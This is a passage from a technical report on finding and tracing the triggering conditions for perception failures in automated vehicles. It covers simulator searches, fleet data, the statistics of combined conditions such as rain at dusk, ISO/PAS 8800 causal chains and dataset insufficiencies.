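2. Simulate each one and record how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was moving.
3. Pick the more dangerous versions as parents, mix their numbers, and change some at random.
4. Simulate the new versions, keep the most dangerous of all, and repeat until the time runs out.

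A version counts as a failure if the car is still moving when it comes within one metre of the pedestrian.

Sorokin and colleagues had a detailed simulator, with lidar and realistic physics, and a simpler one about twice as fast. The simpler one skips perception and gives the driving software the true positions of all obstacles. They trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only for the other cases. The table shows averages over six three-hour searches, with every failure confirmed in the detailed simulator.

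| Search | Versions tried | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 |
| Both, chosen by the classifier | 410 | 247 |

Many of the 247 failures could be near copies, so the researchers also grouped them by how the drive unfolded. The combined search found 94% of the groups, while the detailed simulator alone found 60%.

A failure in simulation does not by itself reveal a triggering condition. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop even with perfect perception, because it needs almost 14 metres at a deceleration of 7 m/s². If a version of this scenario fails in the detailed simulator but not in the simple one, that suggests a problem with perception, although the two simulators also model the car's motion differently.

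This search could not have found glare or rain, because it varied only speeds and distances. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a framework that can also vary disturbances of the camera image. An evolutionary search needs ordered values, so the framework ranks the disturbances by the strength of their effect. By default, the search keeps 75 test cases at a time and runs for 50 generations. The researchers first checked that the lane-keeping system could complete every road without a disturbance, which makes it easier to attribute later failures to the disturbance.

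### Mining what happens on the road

Cars in use encounter conditions that nobody thought to simulate. These conditions occur amid a huge amount of uneventful driving, so the developer has to decide which moments to keep. Useful signals include hard braking, conflicting readings from two sensors, and disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control.

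From such recordings, a developer can proceed in four steps:

1. Save the sensor data from some seconds before and after each signal.
2. Work out what the detector should have reported, for example by tracing objects backwards. A pedestrian whom the car clearly detected at 15 metres was probably already there at 40.
3. Group similar errors, with the methods used for recorded datasets.
4. Compare how often each group's suspected condition occurs among the errors and in ordinary driving.

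The comparison with ordinary driving is easy to neglect. For example, a fleet might record 200 disengagements, 60 of them at dusk. The disengagement rate at dusk is almost four times the rate at other times if 10% of the driving takes place at dusk, but the two rates are equal if 30% does.

Eleven Waymo incidents in closed freeway lanes were reported in autumn 2026, three of them on 9 November. Those three may share a cause, such as one confusing closure, which is a good reason to compare their recordings. But with so few incidents, the cluster is weak evidence of a common condition. If 11 incidents were scattered at random over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, there would be about a one in ten chance of some day having three or more.

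Fleet data can also omit detection failures that nobody reacts to. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement and nobody brakes or takes over, there may be no signal to save the recording. Developers can reduce this problem by saving some recordings at random, or by running a second detector in the background and saving the moments when it disagrees with the first.

The results can guide a simulator search. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users of search methods based on inexpensive simulation generally choose which scenario features to vary without drawing directly on crash records. If road recordings show that cars fail at a certain layout of cones, the developer can add cone positions to the features that the search varies.

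### Rain at dusk

All these methods can reveal conditions that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a developer tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian and taken from a separate drive, and accepts a miss rate of up to 5%.

| Condition | Images | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 8,100 | 81 | 1% |
| Rain, daylight | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Dry, dusk | 900 | 18 | 2% |
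| Rain, dusk | 100 | 8 | 8% |

A report that lists rain and dusk separately would show no problem. The detector missed 26 of the 1,000 pedestrians in rain, or 2.6%, and its miss rate at dusk was the same. The separate effects do not predict the danger of the combination either. Rain alone and dusk alone each raise the miss rate from 1% to 2%. Adding these effects gives an expected rate of 3% for rain at dusk, and multiplying them gives 4%, both below the limit.

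Eight misses in 100 images are still weak evidence that the true rate exceeds 5%, because a detector at the 5% limit would miss eight or more about 13% of the time. The number of images the developer needs depends on the claim. The figures below assume that the rates in the table are the true ones, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Claim | Images needed |
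|---|---|
| The detector misses more in rain at dusk than in rain by day | About 160 for each condition |
| The two effects together are larger than their sum | About 300 for each of the four conditions |
| The miss rate in rain at dusk exceeds 5% | About 400 in rain at dusk |

The last figure comes from the formula

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the limit of 5% and p₁ the true rate of 8%. It gives 383, or about 400 after allowing for the fact that misses come in whole numbers. Only 1% of the images in this example show rain at dusk, so a developer who records in ordinary proportions would need 40,000 images to obtain 400. It is quicker to go out on wet evenings, but the average over all images then no longer describes normal driving.

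The images must also be independent, so Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead of frames. The validation part of nuScenes, a large public dataset, contains only 24 daylight scenes with rain. They left out the night scenes so that the rainy and clear scenes would not also differ in light. That makes the effect of rain easier to isolate, but their comparison could not reveal a combined effect of rain and darkness.

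### Testing many candidates at once

The calculation for rain at dusk assumes that the developer chose that combination in advance. A search tests many combinations and reports the worst, and some will look bad by chance. Nine attributes with two values each give 162 subsets defined by one or two attribute values. If none of these subsets has a real problem, tests with a 5% chance of a false alarm would still flag about eight. Among 3,666 combinations, they would flag about 180.

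Selection can also be harder to notice. In the *VISLIX* trial, one expert searched for cars in snow and adjusted the subset until it included five false detections and eight missed cars. The reported rates imply that the subset contained only three correct detections. A subset chosen to include errors will have a high error rate, so this one supports a hypothesis about snow but does not test it.

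The strictest common remedy divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 162 subsets, 5% becomes 0.03%, and the developer needs roughly 1,200 images of rain at dusk instead of the 400 needed for one test. A less strict remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Zhang and colleagues found that a version of their method remained stable under this correction.

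Developers can also search one set of data freely to pick, say, five candidates, then test only these on recordings not used in the search. They then need to correct for five tests, however many combinations they searched.

Which error matters more depends on the claim. If the aim is to list candidate triggering conditions, a lenient threshold makes sense, because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing, while an overlooked condition may injure someone. When the developer wants to claim that conditions are safe, the more serious error is wrongly judging one of them safe. Patel and Jung point out that a safety argument that relies on several results must divide the permitted error among them.

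This requires a moderate amount of data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 independent, error-free recordings. To show this for ten conditions together, the developer divides the permitted 5% chance of a false conclusion by ten and needs at least 528 such recordings for each condition.

### From a correlation to a triggering condition

Even with enough images, the high miss rate in rain at dusk may have a cause other than the rain or the light. Many pedestrians at that hour are hurrying home under umbrellas and in dark coats, past cars with their headlights on, and the detector might be failing on the umbrellas. Patel and Jung face the same difficulty, because the rainy scenes in nuScenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Gannamaneni and colleagues name the gap between correlation and cause as a limitation of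 their method.

To separate these explanations, a developer has to change the suspected factor and keep everything else the same. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports such an experiment in the driving simulator CARLA. The car first approaches a stop sign under a clear sky with a high sun. The researchers then change the weather or partly cover the sign and leave the rest of the scene as it was, so they can attribute a change in the detector's output to that factor.

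For rain at dusk, the developer would simulate each scene four times, once for each combination of rain or no rain and day or dusk, keeping the pedestrian and coat the same. A fifth version, at dusk with a wet road but no falling rain, could make the description more precise. If the detector fails there too, the condition is a wet road at dusk, and the road stays wet after the rain stops. The nuScenes labels do not distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

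The simulator has to reproduce whatever disturbs the real detector. If it draws streaks of rain in the air but leaves the camera lens dry, testing may wrongly rule out rain as a triggering condition. If its wet roads are too reflective, it may produce missed detections that never happen on real roads. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these outcomes false confidence and false alarms. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 combined measures from more than one area, such as sensor data, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Evidence that simulated images look more realistic is therefore much easier to find than evidence that test results are more reliable.

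Two simulators, both only models of the road, can disagree badly about which scenarios cause failures. In the experiments of Sorokin and colleagues with Autoware Mini, only 6.5% of the failures found in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one, and only 11% of the failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the simple one. The simulators agreed on almost 80% of all scenarios, but these were mainly harmless ones.

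*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares how a small camera-and-lidar car drove matching indoor courses in four setups: pure simulation, a real vehicle with simulated sensor data, a real vehicle with virtual objects inserted into real sensor data, and entirely real driving. Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in steering and braking did. The setup with virtual objects came closest to reality. Indoor tests with a slow model car provide little evidence about rain, but the results suggest that a simulated trigger for a detector needs to be checked with real sensors.

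Rain is especially difficult to simulate because it affects the sensors and the road in complex ways (*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, 2026). Test facilities such as PAVIN, run by the French research centre Cerema, can produce rain and fog in a controlled space. There, a developer can point a real sensor at a mannequin and switch the rain on and off while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Recordings from wet evenings on public roads can then show whether any effect of the rain also appears with ordinary pedestrians. If it appears only in the facility, the artificial rain may be unrealistic, or the condition may be rarer than the developer assumed.

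The developer has now shown that rain at dusk causes misses, but the tracking and planning software may still keep them from leading to hazardous behaviour. In the earlier test with a low sun, the car had time to stop unless the detector missed the mannequin in about 28 consecutive frames. If the detector has an 8% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames, such a run of misses would almost never happen. But an 8% miss rate could also mean that the detector misses one pedestrian in twelve throughout the approach, in which case the car would not brake for that person.

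The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so the developer has to test the whole vehicle, or at least run the recorded misses through its tracking and planning software. If the car always stops in time, rain at dusk remains only a potential triggering condition. A later change, such as a higher permitted speed or a tracker that drops lost objects sooner, could make it an actual triggering condition.

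## How ISO/PAS 8800 traces the errors of an AI component to their causes

A developer who has shown that rain at dusk makes a pedestrian detector miss people still has to find out why. The training images may include too few wet evenings, the annotators may have overlooked dark figures, or the network may respond too strongly to reflections. Collecting more images of wet evenings would fill a gap in the data but would not help if the annotators overlooked dark figures in the new images too.

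ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It proposes a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise, and uses the model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce the risk. The older standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle.

The specification applies to AI systems, meaning items or elements that use one or more AI models. According to the definition quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an AI model makes inferences or predictions from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". A stop-sign detector fits this definition because its weights come from training. The AI system around it can also include ordinary software, such as code that resizes camera images.

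ISO/PAS 8800 also covers components outside the scope of ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but not ISO 21448, to an AI component that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. Such an estimator can still have a functional insufficiency. For example, if its training data contain few measurements from very cold days, it may overestimate the remaining charge in winter.

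### Three sources of an AI error

An AI error is an error of an AI element. It can come from a functional insufficiency, a systematic fault or a random hardware fault. ISO's scope statement for the specification uses a separate name for the error from each source.

| Source | Resulting error | Example for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Output insufficiency | The network misses a sign in fog because it trained on few foggy images |
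| Systematic fault | Systematic error | The car's software swaps red and blue before it passes images to the network |
| Random hardware fault | Random hardware error | A memory cell fails and changes one of the network's weights |

All three examples can end in the same missed stop sign, but retraining the network is the right repair only for the lack of foggy images. Engineers can often identify the source by replaying the recorded image on a second computer with the same software and weights. If the network detects the sign there, the car's computer is suspect. If it misses the sign again, the engineers can compare the network's inputs in the car with those in training, which would reveal the swapped colours. If both checks find nothing wrong, a functional insufficiency is the most likely explanation.

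*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of ISO's requirements in a worked example for the British standards body BSI. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this field. Developers must meet ISO 26262 for hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults, so the new material in ISO/PAS 8800 mainly concerns functional insufficiencies.

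### The cause-and-effect chain in clause 6.7

Clause 6.7 has three parts, headed "Cause-and-effect chain", "Root cause classes" and "Error classification based on the safety impact". ISO's free preview shows only these headings, and the full text must be bought. Published papers and accounts by people involved in standardisation describe part of it.

In the central step of the ISO/PAS 8800 causal chain, as *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an AI error occurs when an AI triggering condition activates either a functional insufficiency or a fault. The error of one AI component can then propagate through the AI system. The chain in ISO 21448 is narrower because a triggering condition there activates only a functional insufficiency, not a fault such as a programming mistake that has no effect until the car enters a tunnel.

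The chain also extends further back, to the reason why the insufficiency exists. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an animal class that is missing from the training data. UL Solutions is a testing and certification company whose experts take part in ISO committees. If the animal is a wild boar, the whole chain could be:

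1. **Root cause:** The developers did not list wild boar among the objects to detect, so the training data contain none.
2. **Functional insufficiency:** The trained network cannot recognise a wild boar.
3. **AI triggering condition:** A wild boar walks onto the road.
4. **AI error:** The detector reports nothing, or reports the wrong class.
5. **Propagation:** The planner receives no obstacle to brake for.
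6. **Hazardous behaviour:** The car continues at full speed.

UL Solutions treats the missing class as a specification insufficiency, although a gap in the data may not always be a gap in the specification.

None of these accounts lists ISO's root-cause classes. *ISO PAS 8800 the safety of AI in road vehicles*, a vendor's overview, mentions data gaps and model limitations as root causes but does not say whether these are ISO's own categories. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude from this part of the clause that an investigator must distinguish a root cause from a symptom. For instance, low confidence scores in fog are a symptom whose root cause may be a shortage of foggy training images.

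Even less is public about the classification by safety impact. According to Hawkins's summary of the design requirements, developers must reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors". The phrase suggests that ISO separates errors that can contribute to violating a safety requirement from harmless ones, such as missing a stop sign on a side road that the car will not enter. It does not show how many classes there are or where the boundaries between them are.

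### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) presents a similar chain and proposes that ISO/PAS 8800, then still in preparation, refer to such a model. Burton led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, according to AcademicJobs' *Simon Burton*. The 2022 model is therefore a good guide to the thinking behind clause 6.7, but not to its wording. It is also narrower, because Burton leaves hardware and software faults to the older standards.

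Burton adapts a general model of dependability, in which a fault can put a system into an erroneous state and that state can lead to a failure. For a trained network, the chain becomes:

limitation of the data or architecture → insufficiency of the model → erroneous output → safety-related failure

A triggering input turns the insufficiency into an erroneous output. Post-processing may then stop the error before it becomes a failure. It might suppress the network's output when the input looks unlike the training data, repeat the calculation in a different way, or check whether the output is plausible. A plausibility check could, for example, discard a detected pedestrian who appears for a single frame and moves at an impossible speed.

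Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector in a table of errors, causes and countermeasures. These are four of its entries:

| Error | Insufficiency of the model | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence scores | Uncalibrated scores | Rescale the scores | None listed |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Train on deliberately altered images | Calculate how much change the network can tolerate |
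| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification | Balance the training set | Compare with data from other sensors |
| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Change in the operating environment | None listed | Detect unfamiliar inputs |

Lack of generalisation appears twice in this extract, with different causes, and an engineer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A better-balanced training set can help if the developers neglected some kinds of pedestrian, but it cannot prepare the network for a type of vehicle that comes onto the market after the car's release.

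Developers can follow the chain forwards, by listing possible insufficiencies and asking what each could cause, or backwards from a failure observed in testing. They can also use it to decide how to divide the work between the network and its post-processing. Later software can check the box left by a false detection, but it has nothing to check when the network misses a pedestrian, unless another sensor has detected the person. It can therefore make sense to train a network that rarely misses people, even if it produces more false detections. Burton also expresses the model as conditions on the probability of failure.

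### Finding a cause that the researchers had planted

Tracing an error back to its cause is difficult even when the cause is already known. Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA took 1,996 recordings of real drives and altered the images in seven ways: extra brightness, darkness, noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a partly blocked sensor. They compared the paths that a learned driving model planned from the original and altered images.

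They first applied SHAP, a widely used method that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its output. In one recording of the car slowly approaching a stop signal, the planned path for the brightened images differed from the original by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked the change in brightness only eighth. Across similar cases, in which the path changed but the model's written explanation did not, SHAP ranked the alteration among the top five influences 53% of the time.

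The researchers also fitted a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others. It linked only three of the seven alterations to changes in the path, or four with a less strict statistical threshold, though a simple comparison of the original and altered recordings showed that all seven had an effect. When the researchers tried to infer the alteration from signals later in the processing, they were right in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% if they had always guessed the most common alteration.

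These results come from a single driving model, and other methods may work better. However, a full investigation under ISO/PAS 8800 would be harder, because each alteration was only a triggering condition, and a developer would also have to find out what in the training data or design made the model sensitive to brightness.

A developer can test a suspected root cause with a simple comparison. For example, a developer may think that a detector misses signs in fog because it was trained on too few foggy images. The developer can train one version with 5,000 extra foggy images and another with 5,000 extra clear ones, then test both in fog. If only the version with the extra foggy images improves, the shortage was probably a cause. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with partly hidden bicycles.

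### Dataset insufficiencies

A dataset insufficiency is a shortcoming of training or test data that can lead to a violated safety requirement. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must look for such shortcomings, their root causes and their possible effects on safety. They must also write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these shortcomings, and link those requirements to the AI system's safety requirements.

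*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800 that can guide the search for an error's causes: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It explains completeness and independence in most detail.

A dataset is incomplete if, for example, it contains no night images although the system is meant to work at night. The cause may be that the collection vehicles drove only during office hours. Buying night images fills the gap in this dataset, but changing the driving schedule also prevents it in the next one.

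Datasets lack independence when information leaks from one to another. If developers split alternate frames of the same video between the training and test sets, the test images are almost copies of the training images. Separating whole videos may not be enough. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues cite research on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the training and test drives often pass through the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, the measured performance of map-building networks fell significantly.

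Gaps in training data can cause AI errors, and gaps in test data can hide them. If neither set contains night images, a detector may fail at night but still pass every test. Comparing the two sets with each other would not reveal this gap, so developers have to compare both with the input space, the set of inputs that the component must handle.

ISO describes a life cycle for the dataset. Developers write the dataset's requirements, design and build the dataset, verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use, and maintain it as conditions change. Safety analysis takes place during the requirements, design and implementation stages, so that developers can correct a gap before labelling thousands of images.

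### The BSI stop-sign example

Hawkins follows these steps for a component that detects stop signs on British roads. The example deals with functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware and software faults to other analyses. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Taking into account the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, Hawkins then derives three requirements:

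- **Missed signs:** The component must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **False detections:** Where there is no stop sign, the component must not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- **Location:** The system must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe such numbers, because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component, and argues that this assumption does not hold for level 3 systems. Hawkins's example does not show how to derive such a target, since it gives neither the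 permitted number of missed signs nor the calculation that leads from that number to 95%.

The target for missed signs also does not specify whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together. If it applies to all frames together, the component could miss one sign in 20 throughout the approach and still meet the target.

The target for false detections is lenient on its own. At 20 frames per second, a 1% error rate means one false stop sign every five seconds. If the errors were independent and the planner braked only after three detections in a row, it would brake wrongly only about once in 14 hours. But the detector may mistake an advertising board for a stop sign in every frame, and requiring three detections would not prevent braking in that case.

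#### One score for three requirements

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects both precision, the share of reported signs that are real, and recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the annotator's box sufficiently. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

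IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Hawkins points out that developers have to justify that the combined score satisfies the original requirements. A high score does not guarantee this. For example, a detector that finds 90% of the signs and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses twice as many signs as the 95% target allows.

The location target raises a similar problem. Suppose a sign 80 metres away is 20 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, and the detector's box is one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short. The IoU is still 0.90, but if the software calculates the sign's distance from the width of the box, the result is about 4 metres too far. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the detector would have to measure the width to within about a third of a pixel, or the software would need another source of information, such as a map.

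#### Conditions and data

The network must also reach the score of 0.90 under varied conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels can be combined in 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 1,728 ways, and Hawkins requires data for every combination that can occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of 1,200 per type, so it cannot contain every combination for every type of sign unless about a third of the combinations are impossible. Hawkins reports that there were too few images with heavy rain and that the developers filled the gap with synthetic ones.

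The photographs came from German roads, so the developers removed signs that do not exist in Britain. This could not add British signs that Germany does not use. It also did not change which side of the road the signs were on. Because Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, most signs stand on the right in Germany and on the left in Britain. If the network learned to expect stop signs on the right, the data have an insufficiency that checking sign types would not reveal.

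#### Haze and the duty to report

People not involved in the development assembled the final verification data. They added images at the extremes of the permitted conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Because fog was a particular concern for this type of camera, they also tested the network on images with increasing artificial haze. Mean average precision stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

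Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test did not include human drivers, so it does not show this. Hawkins also does not convert the haze level into the low, medium and high fog of the requirements. If the image software spreads the haze evenly, the haze also differs from real fog, which hides distant signs more than near ones.

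If high fog corresponds to a haze level above 0.5, the component fails its requirement in part of its input space. Under ISO/PAS 8800, its developers must then report the failure to the team responsible for the surrounding system and record the known insufficiency with the affected part of the input space.

The report is useful only if the vehicle team can recognise that part of the input space. Hawkins describes the input space in two ways, by situations in the world (semantic) and by properties of the data (syntactic). A haze level of 0.5 is a property of an image, but a rule about when the car may drive has to be stated in terms of a situation, such as visibility below 100 metres, so someone has to measure how the two correspond.

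With that information, the vehicle team could restrict the function to lighter fog, an option Hawkins mentions. The software that prepares the images could instead reject any with too much haze and bring the car to a safe state. Hawkins describes this kind of rejection for images that are too dark or too noisy.

Developers can report only the insufficiencies they know about. If the network depends on the side of the road, the haze test would not reveal it, and the vehicle team would receive no warning.

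### A hazard from a component without an integrity level

Developers may also need to derive safety requirements for an AI component that has no Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Abbaspour and colleagues do this for the learned perception in their hands-off driving function, whose unintended activation is rated QM.

In their scenario, an ordinary road runs close to a motorway. The perception component wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the system offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The system then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

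The ISO 26262 and SOTIF analyses gave the hazard the same severity and controllability ratings. The low probability of the situation helped lower the ISO 26262 rating to QM, but the hazard still needed further assessment under ISO 21448.

Abbaspour and colleagues then drew a cause tree, which works backwards from the collision, and identified a hidden learning problem in the perception component as a possible cause. As a proof of concept, they derived requirements for that component. For example:

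- It must classify the car's position as inside or outside the ODD with at least 99% accuracy, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- Its accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by 5 metres.
- Its accuracy must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas.
- If its confidence that the car is inside the ODD falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within a tenth of a second.

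The two limits in the accuracy requirement are hard to reconcile. The component calculates its confidence at least five times per second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of those results to be wrong. The limit of one false classification is compatible with 1,800 wrong results only if a single false classification can last six minutes, which is long enough for a driver to accept the offer and let go of the wheel.

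Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptable risk. At 100 km/h, one false classification every ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres, so to meet this target, no more than one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. Developers would have to show this from the roads on which the errors occur and from how drivers respond to the offer.

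The confidence limit does not help if a hidden learning problem makes the component 95% confident that an ordinary road is a motorway. Developers would therefore need to check the confidence scores against the actual error rate on roads that resemble motorways.

### The ISO 8800 series

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned two preliminary projects for a two-part specification, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. Part 2 will set general requirements and a safety life cycle for any kind of AI, and later parts can refine these for particular methods such as machine learning.

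The term "AI error" has become more prominent over time. In slides from December 2021, Simkin (2021) described the planned scope as safety-related errors due to functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults. The 2024 scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The scope of the new series refers only to undesired vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors", so Part 1 has to define the term and specify whether it still covers all three sources.

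## Where the split fails to sort the errors of a learned component

A developer who has traced missed wild boar to a lack of boar images still has to decide which kind of functional insufficiency the detector has. The definitions in ISO 21448 leave this open, because of an argument with two premises:

1. The training data of a learned component partly replace a written specification.
2. A gap in the training data limits what the network can do.

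If both are true, the lack of boar images is a gap in the specification and also the source of a limit in technical capability, so the developer can call it either a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. A camera does not create this problem, because rewriting the requirement does not change the camera's range. With a network, new data can change both what the developer has asked for and what the network can do.

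### Data in place of a specification

Burton lists the use of training data in place of a detailed specification as one of the new challenges for safety assurance. *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) suggests that one can view the learned model itself as a specification based on training data. If the model were literally its own specification, it could never depart from that specification, so every hazard it caused would come from a specification insufficiency.

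Treating the training set as the whole specification has almost the same result. The specification would then require

f_θ(x_i) = y_i for i = 1 … N

and nothing for any other image. A program could meet it by storing the N training images, returning the annotators' boxes for those and reporting nothing for the rest. A car with this program would ignore practically every pedestrian on the road. A component that met every requirement could therefore still contribute to almost any hazard, and almost every error would count as a specification insufficiency. Salay and Czarnecki make a related point about training, which they say cannot replace verification. A trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

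The premise is more plausible with the word "partly". Burton explains that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" needs refinement. Developers have to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the detector must still find one, and how many consecutive misclassifications the system can tolerate. They can write most of this down as numbers, but the characteristics of a pedestrian are harder to specify, so developers rely on annotators' labels for those.

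Labels and images therefore have different roles. If annotators start boxing people on scooters, they change what "pedestrian" means for this detector. Another thousand images of people in dark coats may improve the detector without changing that meaning. The premise holds for what the labels define, but it is doubtful for the number and variety of examples.

ISO/PAS 8800 separates a dataset from the requirements on it, which helps to distinguish an omission in the requirements from a dataset that falls short of sound ones. ISO 21448 counts these derived requirements as part of the specification, so an omission in them can be a specification insufficiency.

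### From a gap in the data to a limit of the network

Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. The network might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. But it might generalise from people in orange and white, in which case the gap does no harm. Developers therefore have to test whether each gap limits the network, rather than assume that it does.

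A weakness that a network has learned from its data fits ISO's description of a performance insufficiency. One could object that such a weakness is not a limit of "technical capability", since ISO's examples of these limits are mostly properties of equipment. But ISO also counts the misread road sign as a performance insufficiency, and lists low accuracy and misclassification by an algorithm as possible forms.

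Both premises hold for some gaps, so the conclusion follows for those gaps. ISO's definitions do not exclude each other, so this is not a contradiction. Labeling is still difficult because the right label can depend on facts that nobody could find by examining the network.

### A missing animal

UL Solutions attributes the missing animal class to an insufficient specification that left the training set incomplete. This explanation is right if the developer never listed the animal, but the same training set can come about in other ways.

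| Requirement for the detector | Why the data contain no wild boar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect deer, cows and horses | Nobody asked for boar images | Both kinds of insufficiency |
| Detect deer, cows, horses and wild boar | The collection team drove only by day and met none | Performance insufficiency |
| Detect any large animal | The dataset requirements list only deer, cows and horses | Both kinds, if dataset requirements count as specification |

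The training images, labels and resulting networks could be identical in all three cases. An investigator needs the requirements and the data collection records to tell the cases apart.

*What's Really Different with AI?* recommends using what a vehicle will meet in its ODD as a source of necessary class labels. If the ODD includes forest roads, the developer could derive the list of animals from it, but the list would still omit wild boar if nobody asked which animals live in those forests.

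### A detector that passes on average

Suppose a detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians, and road workers in yellow make up 2% of the pedestrians in the test. If the detector finds 97% of the other pedestrians and none of the road workers, its average is

0.98 · 97% + 0.02 · 0% = 95.06%

and it passes. It clearly lacks a capability, but the verdict on the specification depends on how strictly one reads the target. Any target below 100% permits some misses, so a component that met it could still contribute to a hazard. On this reading, every realistic target for perception would be a specification insufficiency.

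A more useful question is whether the permitted misses would make the risk unreasonable. As in Hawkins's stop-sign example, the detector can meet an average target and still miss the same people throughout the approach, so an average is insufficient as a safety requirement.

Burton mentions an equal distribution of errors across classes of input as one possible constraint. If the developer adds a requirement to find 95% of road workers, the detector fails it. The missed workers are then evidence of a performance insufficiency alone, although the network has not changed. The developer can add such a requirement only for groups that someone has named.

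Burton's own analysis of a pedestrian detector crosses the boundary too, by tracing the model's lack of generalisation to underspecification.

### A labelling rule without wheelchairs

Salay and Czarnecki describe a rule for recognising pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture, is very likely a pedestrian. They point out that some pedestrians do not fit this description, such as a person in a wheelchair.

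Suppose a developer overlooks this and gives the rule to the annotators as a definition, and they leave wheelchair users without boxes. During training, the loss rises whenever the network draws a box around a wheelchair user, so the network learns to ignore them. The dataset may contain plenty of images of wheelchair users, and the network may reproduce the annotators' decisions accurately.

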